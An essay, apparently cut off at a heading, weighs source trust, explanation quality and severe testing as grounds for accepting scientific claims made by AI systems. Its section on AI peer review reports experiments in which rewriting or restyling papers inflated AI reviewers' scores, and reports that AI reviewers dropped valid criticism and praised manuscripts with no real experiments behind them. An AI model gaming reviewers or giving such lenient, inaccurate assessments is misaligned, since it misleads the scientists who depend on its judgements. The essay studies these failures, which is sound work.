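# Severe testing as a criterion for accepting scientific claims produced by AI systems

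## AI-made scientific claims and three ways of judging them

Severe testing is the idea, from the philosophy of science, that a claim should be accepted when it has passed a test that would probably have shown it to be wrong if it were wrong. Philosophers and statisticians developed the idea for claims made by people, but it can now also be applied to claims made by AI systems. Systems built on large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text and code) can propose hypotheses, analyse data, write papers and prove theorems. Such a system is commonly called an AI scientist.

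Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, describe how AI scientists are usually built. A language model is connected to tools for searching the literature, running code, criticising drafts and keeping notes between steps. Only a minority of these systems also control laboratory equipment. In the best-known examples from the natural sciences, people still specified the problem, supplied the data and decided what would count as success.

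### What AI systems now claim

The simplest product is an untested hypothesis. Co-Scientist, a group of cooperating AI agents that Google DeepMind (2026) built on its Gemini model, repeatedly generates, debates and revises hypotheses. It proposed existing drugs and drug combinations that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia. Human specialists guided that work, chose which proposals to test, and tested them on cells grown in the laboratory. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that the results are evidence for the hypotheses tested but do not show that the drugs help patients. Untested proposals need particular caution. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites work in which AI-generated ideas lost more of their promise than human ideas once researchers carried them out.

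Other claims are findings from existing data. Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech* presents a team of AI agents that analysed 55,984 past clinical trials. The analysis found that a drug's progress through trials and its rate of adverse events are linked to how specific its target is to particular types of cell. Kosmos, an AI scientist that turns a dataset into a written report, produces claims of the same kind.

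The border with hypotheses is not sharp. The Stanford project describes its analyses as generating hypotheses that need further testing. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* (October 2026) likewise describes "leads" in data from millions of brain cells. A pattern can also be real without anyone knowing what it means. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) announced that agents running on the company's model, Claude, had found an unknown enzyme system in DNA data. Its repeats resemble CRISPR, the bacterial DNA pattern behind modern gene editing, but nobody yet knows what the system does. Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the announcement had become controversial within about two weeks.

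A complete paper makes many claims, such as that the method is sound, that the experiments took place as described, and that the results support the conclusion. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system that automated parts of a project on training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard training method. The human researchers thoroughly checked and edited one paper before submitting it to ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, which accepted it for a main conference talk after peer review. They stress that the paper was not the system's unaltered output and that they remain responsible for its claims. An earlier system, The AI Scientist, came closer to full automation.

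The last kind of claim is a mathematical proof, which differs from the others because a computer can check it line by line if someone writes it in a suitable formal language. For example, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released it that month. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The day after the proof's release, the community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

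### Why acceptance has become a pressing question

Science has always had unreliable papers and filters against them. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that those filters relied on papers being hard to produce. A plausible paper used to take expertise, data and months of labour, which kept many weak papers out. AI has reduced the effort of producing a paper without a comparable reduction in the effort of checking one. Every reviewer and reader who wants to check a paper's argument must still reconstruct it from the prose, while the author only has to write it once. In Ma's account, filtering works only while the effort of checking one paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within the community's capacity.

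arXiv, the largest server where researchers post papers before peer review, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Boboris names AI tools as one cause of the increase. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. From October the server limited how often anyone may submit, at first to two papers a month (telescoper, 2026, a blog post). Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026). These counts show the load on moderators but don't measure how many of the papers are wrong.

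Reviewers feel the same pressure. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence drew nearly 29,000 papers, about twice as many as the year before. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) notes that the conference's reviewing committee tripled to 28,000 people. Not every field can recruit that many reviewers. *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (Texas A&M Stories, 2026) describes journals with surging submissions and a shrinking pool of reviewers.

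How long a check takes depends heavily on the subject. Bisht and colleagues compare three cases. A proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, accepts a result or returns a detailed error within seconds. In the search for new materials, a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for a material's stability. Trying to make the material can take months, and someone must then interpret the outcome. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, draw the same contrast between mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no time or money, and biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

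Ma doubts that better models alone will close the gap between producing papers and checking them, partly because one improved generator can produce many more papers while a checker must work through them one at a time. There is also some evidence that AI checkers are lenient. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), language models rated nearly all the research hypotheses in the upper middle of the scale, while human experts marked weak ones harshly.

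*Phantom Evidence* (2026) offers a simple model of what follows if checking does not speed up. It estimates the amount of spurious evidence in circulation by roughly multiplying the rate of publication, the average amount of spurious evidence per publication, and the average time that evidence survives. Doubling the publication rate alone doubles the total, and doubling the amount per paper as well quadruples it. The model helps in reasoning about the problem but does not measure it, and multiplying the averages ignores any link between how much spurious evidence a paper contains and how long that evidence lasts.

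Readers could once roughly judge scientific work by its writing. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether they still can. The team looked for statistical signs of language-model use in the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints from three repositories. Authors whose abstracts began to show these signs went on to post 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the repository, than similar authors whose abstracts did not. The researchers then scored the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length, and checked which preprints later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI use, but a worse chance among papers with them. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference showed the same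 reversal.

The study cannot establish that the language models caused these changes, its detector probably misses text that authors edited heavily, and its data end in June 2024, well before the current models. But the loss of the signal is hard to dismiss, because polished prose has become even easier to produce since then. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may respond by relying more on an author's pedigree and institution.

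### Believing, publishing, building on and acting on a claim

"Accepting" a claim can mean at least four things: believing that it is true or probably true, publishing it as worth other researchers' attention, using it as a premise in further work, or acting on it, for example by treating a patient.

Robin, an AI scientist described in a paper that *Nature* published in May 2026, shows that a claim can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. Robin proposed a drug candidate for dry age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. Researchers then built on that result with follow-up studies that Robin suggested, which identified possible new drug targets. According to the press notice from Nature Asia, the treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. A reader can consistently think that the paper deserved publication and the follow-up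 was worthwhile, hold no firm belief that the drug works, and refuse to prescribe it.

The amount of evidence needed can differ for each decision because some mistakes do more harm than others. Giving a patient a harmful treatment is far worse than wasting some weeks of a laboratory's time on a follow-up experiment. Acting on a claim does not always require the most evidence of the four decisions. A doctor may order a cheap and harmless extra test because of a claim that the doctor thinks is probably false.

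The checks a claim needs also depend on its scope. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) argues that testing a system's output against held-out data is enough for many practical uses. A general scientific claim, however, also covers conditions from which nobody has data yet. The paper therefore asks for at least one check of the proposed mechanism before anyone accepts a novel claim, and would treat any generalisation as provisional until someone has tested it under different conditions. Someone might reasonably use a formula within the range where it has worked without believing that it is a law.

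A finding can be verified without anyone understanding it. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) calls a finding "verified" when someone has checked its correctness by methods that the research community accepts, such as replication or formal proof-checking. The paper proposes that authors who report an AI-found result should state whether any human can explain why it holds.

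### The statistical terms in one example

Suppose an AI scientist reports that people who carry a certain variant of a gene respond better to a drug. Researchers give the drug to 100 carriers and 100 non-carriers. Of the carriers, 56 improve; of the non-carriers, 40 do. (The numbers here and below are imaginary.)

The null hypothesis is that the effect is absent, which here means that carriers and non-carriers respond equally often. Even if that is true, chance would usually produce some difference between the two groups. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming the null hypothesis is true. For this gap of 16 percentage points, a standard comparison of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.02. That does not mean there is a 2% probability that the gene is irrelevant, because the calculation assumes that it is.

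Researchers commonly report an effect when the p-value falls below 0.05. That threshold sets the false-positive rate, the probability that the test reports an effect when there is none, at 5%. Power is the probability that the test detects an effect of a stated size when it exists. If 60% of all carriers and 40% of all non-carriers would respond, a trial of this size has a power of about 80%. If the figures were 50% and 40%, the power would be only about 30%, and a trial that found no effect would be weak evidence against the gene having one.

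Calculating the probability that the claim is true also requires the prior odds, meaning the odds on the hypothesis before the data come in. One possible guide is the system's hit rate, the share of its hypotheses that are true. If 1 in 100 of its gene claims is true, the prior odds are 1 to 99.

The Bayes factor then measures how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Take the data to be simply that the trial reported an effect, and suppose that every true claim involves the 20-point gap. The Bayes factor is then 0.80 divided by 0.05, or 16. Multiplying it by the prior odds gives the posterior odds, the odds after the data:

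posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds = 16 × 1/99 ≈ 0.16

This corresponds to a probability of about 14%. If instead 1 in 5 of the system's claims were true, the prior odds would be 1 to 4, the posterior odds 4 to 1, and the probability 80%. The same arithmetic is easier to see in counts, for 1,000 claims about different genes, with one trial for each:

| | Hit rate of 1 in 100 | Hit rate of 1 in 5 |
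|---|---|---|
| True claims | 10 | 200 |
| True claims for which the trial reports an effect | 8 | 160 |
| False claims | 990 | 800 |
| False claims for which the trial reports an effect | about 50 | 40 |
| Share of reported effects that are real | about 14% | 80% |

The false-positive rate is 5% in both columns, but about 86% of reported effects are false in one and 20% in the other. Using the exact response counts, rather than only the fact that the trial reported an effect, would change the Bayes factor. The size of the change would depend on the response rates each hypothesis predicts.

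### Three candidate criteria

One possible reason to accept the gene claim is its source. People accept many claims because they come from a laboratory with a good record, a trusted instrument, or a journal with careful editors. Judging the gene claim by this criterion means finding out how reliable the system has been on similar questions and who vouches for its work.

A second possible reason is the quality of the explanation. The claim might come with an explanation of how the variant alters the protein the drug binds to, and why that makes the drug more effective. On this criterion, a good explanation accounts for the effect, and its details are hard to change without ruining the explanation.

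The third way is severe testing, which accepts a claim only if it has survived a test that would probably have exposed an error if there were one, such as a trial with new patients and an analysis that the researchers fixed in advance. The system's track record and the appeal of its explanation may help researchers choose what to test, but they do not replace the test.

"Severe" has three rival definitions. For the philosopher Karl Popper, a test is severe when it is a genuine attempt to refute the hypothesis and the result the hypothesis predicts would be unlikely given what else was known. For Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, a test is severe when its procedure would very probably have given a result that fits the claim less well if the claim were false. Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them in light of data, judge severity by how much more probable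 the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. For the same gene trial, Popper would ask whether anyone had reason to expect the difference without the hypothesis, Mayo would ask how often such a trial would give a misleading result, and a Bayesian would ask for the factor of 16 and the prior odds.

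## The case for judging a claim by its source

Almost everything a scientist knows comes from other people. A biologist who uses a published gene sequence did not sequence the gene, and few doctors who cite a clinical trial have seen the patients' records. Philosophers use the term epistemic dependence for knowledge that rests on other people's work, which the person has not checked. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, credits the philosopher John Hardwig with starting the current discussion of it. Hardwig held that where a community divides up its intellectual work, the trustworthiness of its members is "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". No member of a large collaboration can justify the whole result alone, so either only the group knows the result or each member knows it partly on trust.

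Scientists may lack the time to check a collaborator's part of the work, and they often lack the expertise, so they have to trust the collaborator. Safeguards such as peer review do not remove this dependence, because scientists must then trust the reviewers. Anyone who refused to accept a claim without testing it personally would have to give up most of science.

Judging a claim by its source requires knowing which sources to trust. In 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He suggested looking at how well each one argues, whether other experts agree, what credentials each holds, what interests might bias them, and how often each has been right before. He thought this last test might be the best guide. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, treats AI systems as sources of testimony too, so choosing a system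 to rely on resembles choosing between human experts.

### From reliable people to reliable processes

Reliabilism, which Goldman set out in 1979, is the view that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The process can run in a machine, and nobody needs to know how it works. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, note that on such views an AI system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth, as long as the outputs reliably track it.

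In 2018 the philosophers Durán and Formanek applied reliabilism to computer simulations. Koskinen reports that they gave four grounds for calling a simulation reliable: procedures that verify and validate its results, a check that the results are robust, its history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

Scientists already judge claims by their source when they use AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Zakharova (2024) observes in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that researchers mostly take AlphaFold's predictions at face value in further modelling, for example in drug discovery, and run experiments much later. They build on a predicted structure long before anyone gives a patient a drug based on it. Testing every structure first would make the system much less useful.

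### Koskinen's objection and the replies to it

Koskinen doubts that reliability is enough, and begins by distinguishing between relying on something and trusting someone. A rope that breaks disappoints the climber, but a colleague who fakes data betrays everyone who used the data. Many philosophers hold that scientific collaboration needs this stronger kind of trust, because scientists must assume that their colleagues are honest, follow accepted procedures and make acceptable choices about which risks of error to run. Such trust is appropriate only toward someone who can take responsibility for their actions.

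Instruments have fitted into this picture so far because a scientist who does not understand how a microscope works can trust the people who designed and built it. Koskinen argues that many AI systems do not fit because they are "essentially opaque", a phrase that goes back to the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Their computations are so fast and complex that no human being could know everything that matters about how they reach a result. This is as true of the developers as of the users. For example, one team designed a small printed patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene as a toaster, and it was not entirely clear why the patch worked. Scientists who use such systems therefore depend on something that cannot take responsibility for its results, and its developers do not understand it well enough to take full responsibility either.

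Koskinen argues that the leading account of why scientists may depend on each other fails to cover their dependence on opaque AI. Koskinen does not argue that the AI's outputs are false or that scientists should stop using them. In Koskinen's view, Durán and Formanek describe scientists' practice well but leave out responsibility.

Ortmann (2025) argues in *Of Opaque Oracles* that dependence on AI poses no new problem. In Ortmann's view, scientists can justifiably rely on AlphaFold2, for example, although nobody understands everything it learned in training. They need convincing empirical evidence that the system is reliable in the given context, and trustworthy researchers who evaluated it properly. Peters (2024) adds in *Living with Uncertainty* that uncertainty is unavoidable in human science too, so demanding full transparency may hold AI to an unusually high standard. Duede (2022), however,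 argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that the principles that entitle scientists to rely on deep learning are philosophically new.

Ortmann's reply is convincing for AlphaFold, which gives one kind of answer to one kind of question, and whose answers researchers can compare with structures measured in the laboratory. The reply is harder to apply to an AI scientist that works across genetics, brain chemistry and solar cells and makes claims that nobody can yet check against known answers. Whether it applies there depends largely on how broadly one defines "the given context".

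### Track record

The AI scientist Kosmos has one of the more detailed published track records. In *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, who built the system, took 102 statements from three reports that they considered representative. Expert scientists then tried to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature, without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had based it on.

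| Type of statement | Share judged accurate | Count implied by the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Statements about existing literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretations combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All statements | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Interpretations did worst, and they are usually what makes a finding interesting. Mitchener and colleagues think the likely reason is a tendency to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. The interpretation figure, 11 out of 19, is also the least certain. Its standard 95% interval is about 36% to 77%, and even that assumes the statements are independent, although they come from only three reports.

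Three reports are weak evidence of how accurate a system will be in a new field. Mitchener and colleagues found that the results of some runs depended on how people had prepared the data. They also warn that the wording of the research objective affects a run's direction, and that repeated runs may not make the same discoveries. A track record also describes only a particular version of a system. These figures date from November 2025, and a successor built on newer models might do much better or fail in different places.

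Applying the average to a single claim is harder still. Each discovery that Kosmos describes in a report involves about 25 claims. At 79.4% accuracy, about five of them would be wrong, and the average doesn't show which five. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, point out that a source can be reliable on average while failing to recognise the limits of its reliability in a specific case. AI systems are especially uneven, performing impressively on one task and failing on a similar one, so users may not notice when they have moved to a task the system fails at. AlphaFold partly avoids this problem because it attaches a confidence estimate to each part of a predicted structure. For a Kosmos claim that nobody has examined, the average can serve as a prior, and it can help a laboratory decide which claims to check first.

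### Accountability

Human scientists have a reason to be careful, because if a claim is wrong, others can ask for the data, demand a correction and think less of the author. An AI system has no career to protect, so the people who publish its work usually answer for it, as with *The Agentic Scientist*. Koskinen discusses a more ambitious version, in which a person and an AI system together count as one extended agent and the person takes responsibility for the whole. On one account of such agents, by the philosophers Palermos and Pritchard, the person must be able to monitor how the instrument is working.

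Vouching for a whole Kosmos report is a lot to ask of the person who signs it. In an average run, the system reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Mitchener and colleagues estimate that a person would need about four months to do the same amount of reading and analysis. Every statement in a report links to the code or paper behind it, so the signatory can check any one statement, but hardly all of them. Readers can learn from the signature who is responsible if the report is wrong, but not whether anyone looked for the error.

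Conferences have started to write rules about AI use in papers. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, does not allow purely AI-written papers at its main conference, and authors must state how they used AI. Yanan Sui, ICLR's senior workshop chair, described these rules in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, but admits that journals and conferences usually lack tools that reliably detect undeclared use.

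### Peer review by people

In 2025, the AI Scientist's makers submitted three of its papers for peer review at an ICLR workshop on negative and unexpected results. The technical report *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes how they chose the papers. The system generated about forty research ideas, and the researchers picked three. They ran the system several times on each idea and submitted the best paper from each set of runs without editing it. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones.

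One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The other two scored below it. The team had agreed beforehand to withdraw any successful paper, so the organisers never carried out the final assessment, or meta-review. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers could in theory still have rejected the paper at that stage.

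*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the later account in *Nature*, gives the workshop's acceptance rate as 70%. If each of three submissions independently had a 70% chance, the probability of at least one acceptance would be 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. Getting one paper accepted was therefore an easy test to pass, particularly after people had picked the best candidates. The experiment supports the claim that the system could produce at least one paper that passed review, which is what the team wanted to find out. It was not designed to measure how often the system succeeds.

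The makers found a more serious problem when they inspected the code behind the successful paper. About 57% of the data overlapped between the training set and the test set. A model tested on examples from its training data may have memorized the answers, which makes the test results unreliable. According to the makers' summary, the reviewers wanted a better justification of the method, more types of neural network and a wider range of tasks. The summary contains no mention of the overlap, which would have been hard to spot without examining the code or data.

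Papers by human authors also get through peer review with hidden errors. Torres (2026), in *No. 034*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, reports an audit that found substantive coding errors in 26 of 110 published economics and political science articles. Peer review has never guaranteed that results are correct. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, warns that scientists have a history of taking markers of credibility out of context and using them for purposes they do not suit. Citing the workshop scores as evidence that the AI-written paper's results are correct would repeat this mistake, because the reviewers were judging whether the paper was worth presenting.

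### Peer review by AI

If there are too few human reviewers, AI reviewers might take over some of the work. Lu and colleagues built an AI reviewer and compared its verdicts with past conference decisions. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers, was 66% on papers from 2025. Human reviewers had reached the same figure in an earlier experiment in which two committees judged the same papers. But the AI reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, while the human reviewers accepted 17% of those that the other committee had rejected. The human reviewers also rejected far more of the papers that the other committee had accepted. If weak papers are easy to produce, a lenient reviewer will let many of them through.

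AI reviewers also respond to things unrelated to the science. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model rewrote 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points, although the additions were mostly unfounded, such as interpretations that the experiments did not support. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) describes a stronger attack that changed only the presentation and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points. Scores from repeated reviews of an unchanged paper had a standard deviation of only 0.10 to 0.28 points, so chance cannot explain the gain.

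A clearer paper may deserve a somewhat higher score. But *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of such attacks, reports that AI reviewers sometimes softened or dropped their criticism of unchanged limitations. The survey also cites an experiment in which AI reviewers favourably assessed AI-written manuscripts that were not based on real experiments.

Language models can judge the same paper differently depending on what they are told about it. Torres summarises an experiment by Bastien Le Guellec and Su Hwan Kim, who had four language models review 200 published papers. Adding one sentence to the instructions, saying that the authors had already revised the manuscript once, raised the overall acceptance rate from 4% to 18%. For one model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, it rose from 15.5% to 68.5%. Le Guellec and Kim conclude that reviewers must be accountable for the experiments they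 request, and that a language model cannot be.

Other results are more encouraging. *AI for Auto-Research* cites a study in which 45 expert scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. The scientists found AI reviewers better than the top human reviewers on some dimensions, though with recurring weaknesses. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured directly how many errors AI reviewers catch. They gave twelve AI reviewers 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning in which they had planted 357 errors, including flipped signs, inconsistent numbers and misreported citations.

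Small models trained on past reviews detected as few as about 2% of the planted errors, while the best system detected 81% in the machine learning papers and 71% in the astrophysics papers. Detection rates for three leading models given the same instructions differed by about 50 percentage points. Misreported citations in astrophysics were especially hard to catch. A system that had to retrieve and read the cited papers found 47% of them, and no other system found more than 27%. Planted errors may differ from the ones authors make naturally. Still, these rates help a reader judge how much to trust a favourable review, while knowing only that an AI reviewed the paper is almost no help.

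### Track records as a summary of past tests

Defenders of source trust can argue that a good track record is itself the result of tests, so trusting a source is a way of using those results without repeating the tests. In Goldman's example, a layperson cannot follow an astronomer's calculations but can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. After enough successes, the astronomer's next prediction is credible before anyone has checked it. AlphaFold2 earned its reputation in a similar way, in a competition where entrants predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Ortmann's demand for empirically established reliability fits the same pattern.

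The reply succeeds, but it makes the value of a track record depend on how demanding the tests behind it were. If a system's papers have passed a thousand lenient reviews, its record is long but provides only weak evidence that its next claim is true. A record also supports only claims that resemble those already tested. The astronomer predicts the next eclipse with the same calculations as the last one, but an AI scientist's most interesting claims may be the ones that least resemble its earlier work.

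Tests in turn depend on trust. Few readers witness the tests whose results they accept, so they rely on people's reports that a trial took place, followed the plan and came out as described. Even the accuracy figures for Kosmos come from a study that its makers organised. Someone who accepts only severely tested claims still needs honest testers who can answer for their mistakes, and those testers will be harder to identify once AI systems run the tests and write the reports.

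## The case for judging a claim by what it explains

A source's track record helps least when a claim is unlike anything the source has got right before. A reader can still judge such a claim by its content, especially by how well it explains the facts. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher Peter Lipton each defended a version of this idea, though they disagreed about what we may conclude from a good explanation.

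### Explanations that are hard to vary

In a Greek myth, winter comes because a magic seed compels Persephone to return to the underworld every year, and her mother Demeter makes the world cold while she grieves. Deutsch (2011), in *The Reach of Explanations*, points out that this myth is testable. If Demeter's grief causes winter, winter must come everywhere at once, and a visit to Australia, where it is summer during the Greek winter, would refute the myth. Testability alone therefore cannot separate science from myth.

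Deutsch thinks the myth's real fault is that its details are interchangeable. In his variant, Persephone escapes and takes revenge each spring by filling the underworld with cold air, which drives hot air to the surface and causes summer. This version fits the same observations but asserts almost the opposite about what happened. Learning that the seasons are reversed in Australia would not have helped the Greeks much, because they could have added that Demeter pushes the warmth away from her into the southern hemisphere.

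The modern explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis is tilted and keeps pointing in the same direction as the planet goes round the sun. Each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year, when the rays strike it more directly and heat it more. Every part of this explanation helps account for the seasons, and people can check the parts without looking at the seasons. For example, a surface that faces away from a fire heats up less, and the same tilt accounts for the sun's changing height in the sky. The explanation also implies that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons. If they had the same seasons at the same time, no small change to the explanation would make it fit. Deutsch calls such an explanation hard to vary.

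On this view, a test is worth doing only when the explanation is already good, and scientists rightly reject most theories without any experiment. Deutsch (2015), in *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, adds that a decisive test needs at least two good explanations that lead to different expectations. Without a good rival, a surprising result only shows a problem somewhere. When neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light, nobody came up with a good new theory, and the fault turned out to be a loose optical cable.

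There has been an attempt to put the idea into a formula. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which concerns explanations of what happens inside neural networks, gives an explanation E the score

hv(E) = log(Acc(E)) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is its accuracy and k(E) its complexity. E is hard to vary if its score is at a local maximum, so that small edits do not improve it. The Persephone myth fails, because deleting the magic seed makes it simpler without making it less accurate. "Demeter did it" is harder to deal with. Deutsch uses it as an example of an explanation that is very simple and still easy to vary. Replacing Demeter with another god leaves both terms of the score unchanged, so the formula rules this explanation out only if a tie counts as a failure.

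### The loveliest and the likeliest explanation

Cabrera notes that the philosopher Gilbert Harman appears to have coined the phrase "inference to the best explanation" in 1965. Under this rule, one may believe a hypothesis over its competitors if it would, if true, explain the facts and no competitor would explain them better. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, adds that the best explanation must also be good enough, since scientists sometimes reject every available explanation.

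The "best" explanation could mean the likeliest, which is most probably true, or the loveliest, which would provide the most understanding if it were true. Lipton's example is that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power", which is almost certainly correct but explains almost nothing. Lipton argues that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. Otherwise, the advice to infer the best explanation would only tell them to believe the most probable one, without helping them work out which one that is. The qualities that make an explanation lovely include precision, simplicity, a detailed mechanism, and the ability to cover many kinds of facts or connect seemingly unrelated ones.

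Good explanations also account for contrasts. In the nineteenth century, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis investigated childbed fever, which was killing women in his hospital. Nearly all the cases were in one of its two maternity wards. That counted against explanations such as bad air over the whole district, which would have affected both wards. Medical students examined women only in the ward with nearly all the cases, and often came there straight from autopsies. Semmelweis concluded that the students were carrying the infection, and the fever declined in that ward after he made them disinfect their hands.

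It is less clear why lovely explanations should tend to be true. Lipton himself asks, "Why should we suppose that ours is the loveliest of all possible worlds?" His answer is that the success of any other way of reasoning beyond the evidence would be just as mysterious. That may satisfy someone worried about scepticism in general, but it gives no reason to prefer explanation to testing as a criterion. Some of the virtues even pull the wrong way. A detailed mechanism gives more understanding than a vague one, but each added detail is another thing that could be false, so the detailed version is less probable. (Popper welcomed this, because a claim that says more gives a test more to refute.)

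Deutsch avoids the problem by denying that explanations or experiments ever make a theory probable. He says scientists "accept" a theory only in the sense that they propose it and fail to find a better one. His view still allows people to rely on a theory in practice. He thinks quantum theory and general relativity are presumably both false, since they contradict each other, but he expects the predictions of both to hold in any experiment that anyone currently proposes.

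### Correlations that hold for no known reason

Suppose an AI scientist finds, in one hospital's records, the gene effect from the earlier example, in which carriers of a variant respond better to a drug. The pattern also holds in records from the same hospital that it had set aside for checking. But carriers at this hospital may happen to be younger, and younger patients may respond better. The set-aside records would contain the same coincidence, so the claim would pass however many records were checked. Someone who asked why the variant should matter would at least notice that nobody had given a reason. In his talk *A new way to explain explanation*, Deutsch compares forecasting that a statistical trend will continue, without a good account of its cause, to saying that a wizard did it.

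Supporters of severe testing can reply that the set-aside records were a poor test, and that a trial with patients of the same age would have exposed the mistake. That is true, but the trial's designer has to suspect that age matters and that, say, the day of the week does not. These suspicions come from explanations, so explanations help determine which tests are severe. Deutsch likewise argues that a testable theory must at least explain which other factors could distort the experiment.

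*Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) reports such a pattern in a simulated particle detector buried in ice. AI agents had to find a way to tell electrons from muons, their heavier relatives, by the arrival times of the light they produce. Three of the five agents given no hints calculated the share of light that arrived in roughly the first quarter of each event. When the particle was 10 metres from the detector, the share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. More data at that distance would have confirmed the difference, but at 25 metres both shares were 51%.

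Asking these agents for an explanation would not have prevented the mistake, because all three had one. They took the difference to mean that electrons produce a sharper initial burst of light. In fact, electrons at 10 metres produced about eight times as much light as muons. A few late arrivals stretched the total duration of each event, so most of the light fell into the first quarter of that duration. When Eulig measured the share of light arriving in the first nanosecond instead, the order reversed, with 37% for muons and 17% for electrons.

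### A plausible mechanism for almost any result

Language models draw on a great deal of biology, physics and medicine, and can usually find some connection between a cause and an effect. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plausibility Is Not Prediction*, tested whether such connections predict anything. The task was to reason through the biology and then predict whether a given drug would change the activity of a given gene in a given type of cell. In one set of melanoma cells, the correct answer was yes for 29.0% of the test questions. With one standard prompt, 92.1% of a language model's answers were yes.

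Yuan and colleagues also built a simple predictor that used only how often each gene had responded to other drugs. It often matched or beat the language models on the overall scores. On individual genes, the models were close to chance at predicting which drugs would have an effect. The models' explanations were biologically plausible but contained little information about the particular drug. The models tested included fairly small ones, so the leading systems may answer yes less often.

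Yuan and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles Semmelweis's comparison of the two wards. For each question, they collected related drugs that had changed the same gene and related drugs that had not. Even a weighted vote among these cases, without a language model, raised the score for individual genes from 0.50, which is chance, to as much as 0.63. The score is the probability that the method ranks a drug that affects the gene above one that does not. A score of 0.63 is still modest, but the improvement came from evidence about what made a difference. Language models also predicted better when given the same comparisons.

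The wording of the question also matters. *The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025) gave five language models series of numbers and asked them to identify the rule. When the series was random, the models recognised this in only 12.8% of cases on average. The figure rose to 75.8% when the prompt allowed for there being no rule. A researcher who asks an AI scientist for the mechanism behind a result should probably add that there may not be one.

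Even when an effect is real, the data may fit many mechanisms. McCormick (2026), in *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models*, gives the example of the old theory that foul air causes disease. Foul air did predict disease, and cleaning up cities often improved people's health, so more observations of the same kind could not have shown that the theory was wrong. Only evidence that separated the smell from the microbes could do that. McCormick calls it "narrative collapse" when a language model turns a set of incompatible mechanisms into one fluent account. People do this too, and how often current systems do it is an open question. McCormick recommends reporting which mechanisms still fit the data and what evidence would tell them apart.

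### Trying to reverse an explanation

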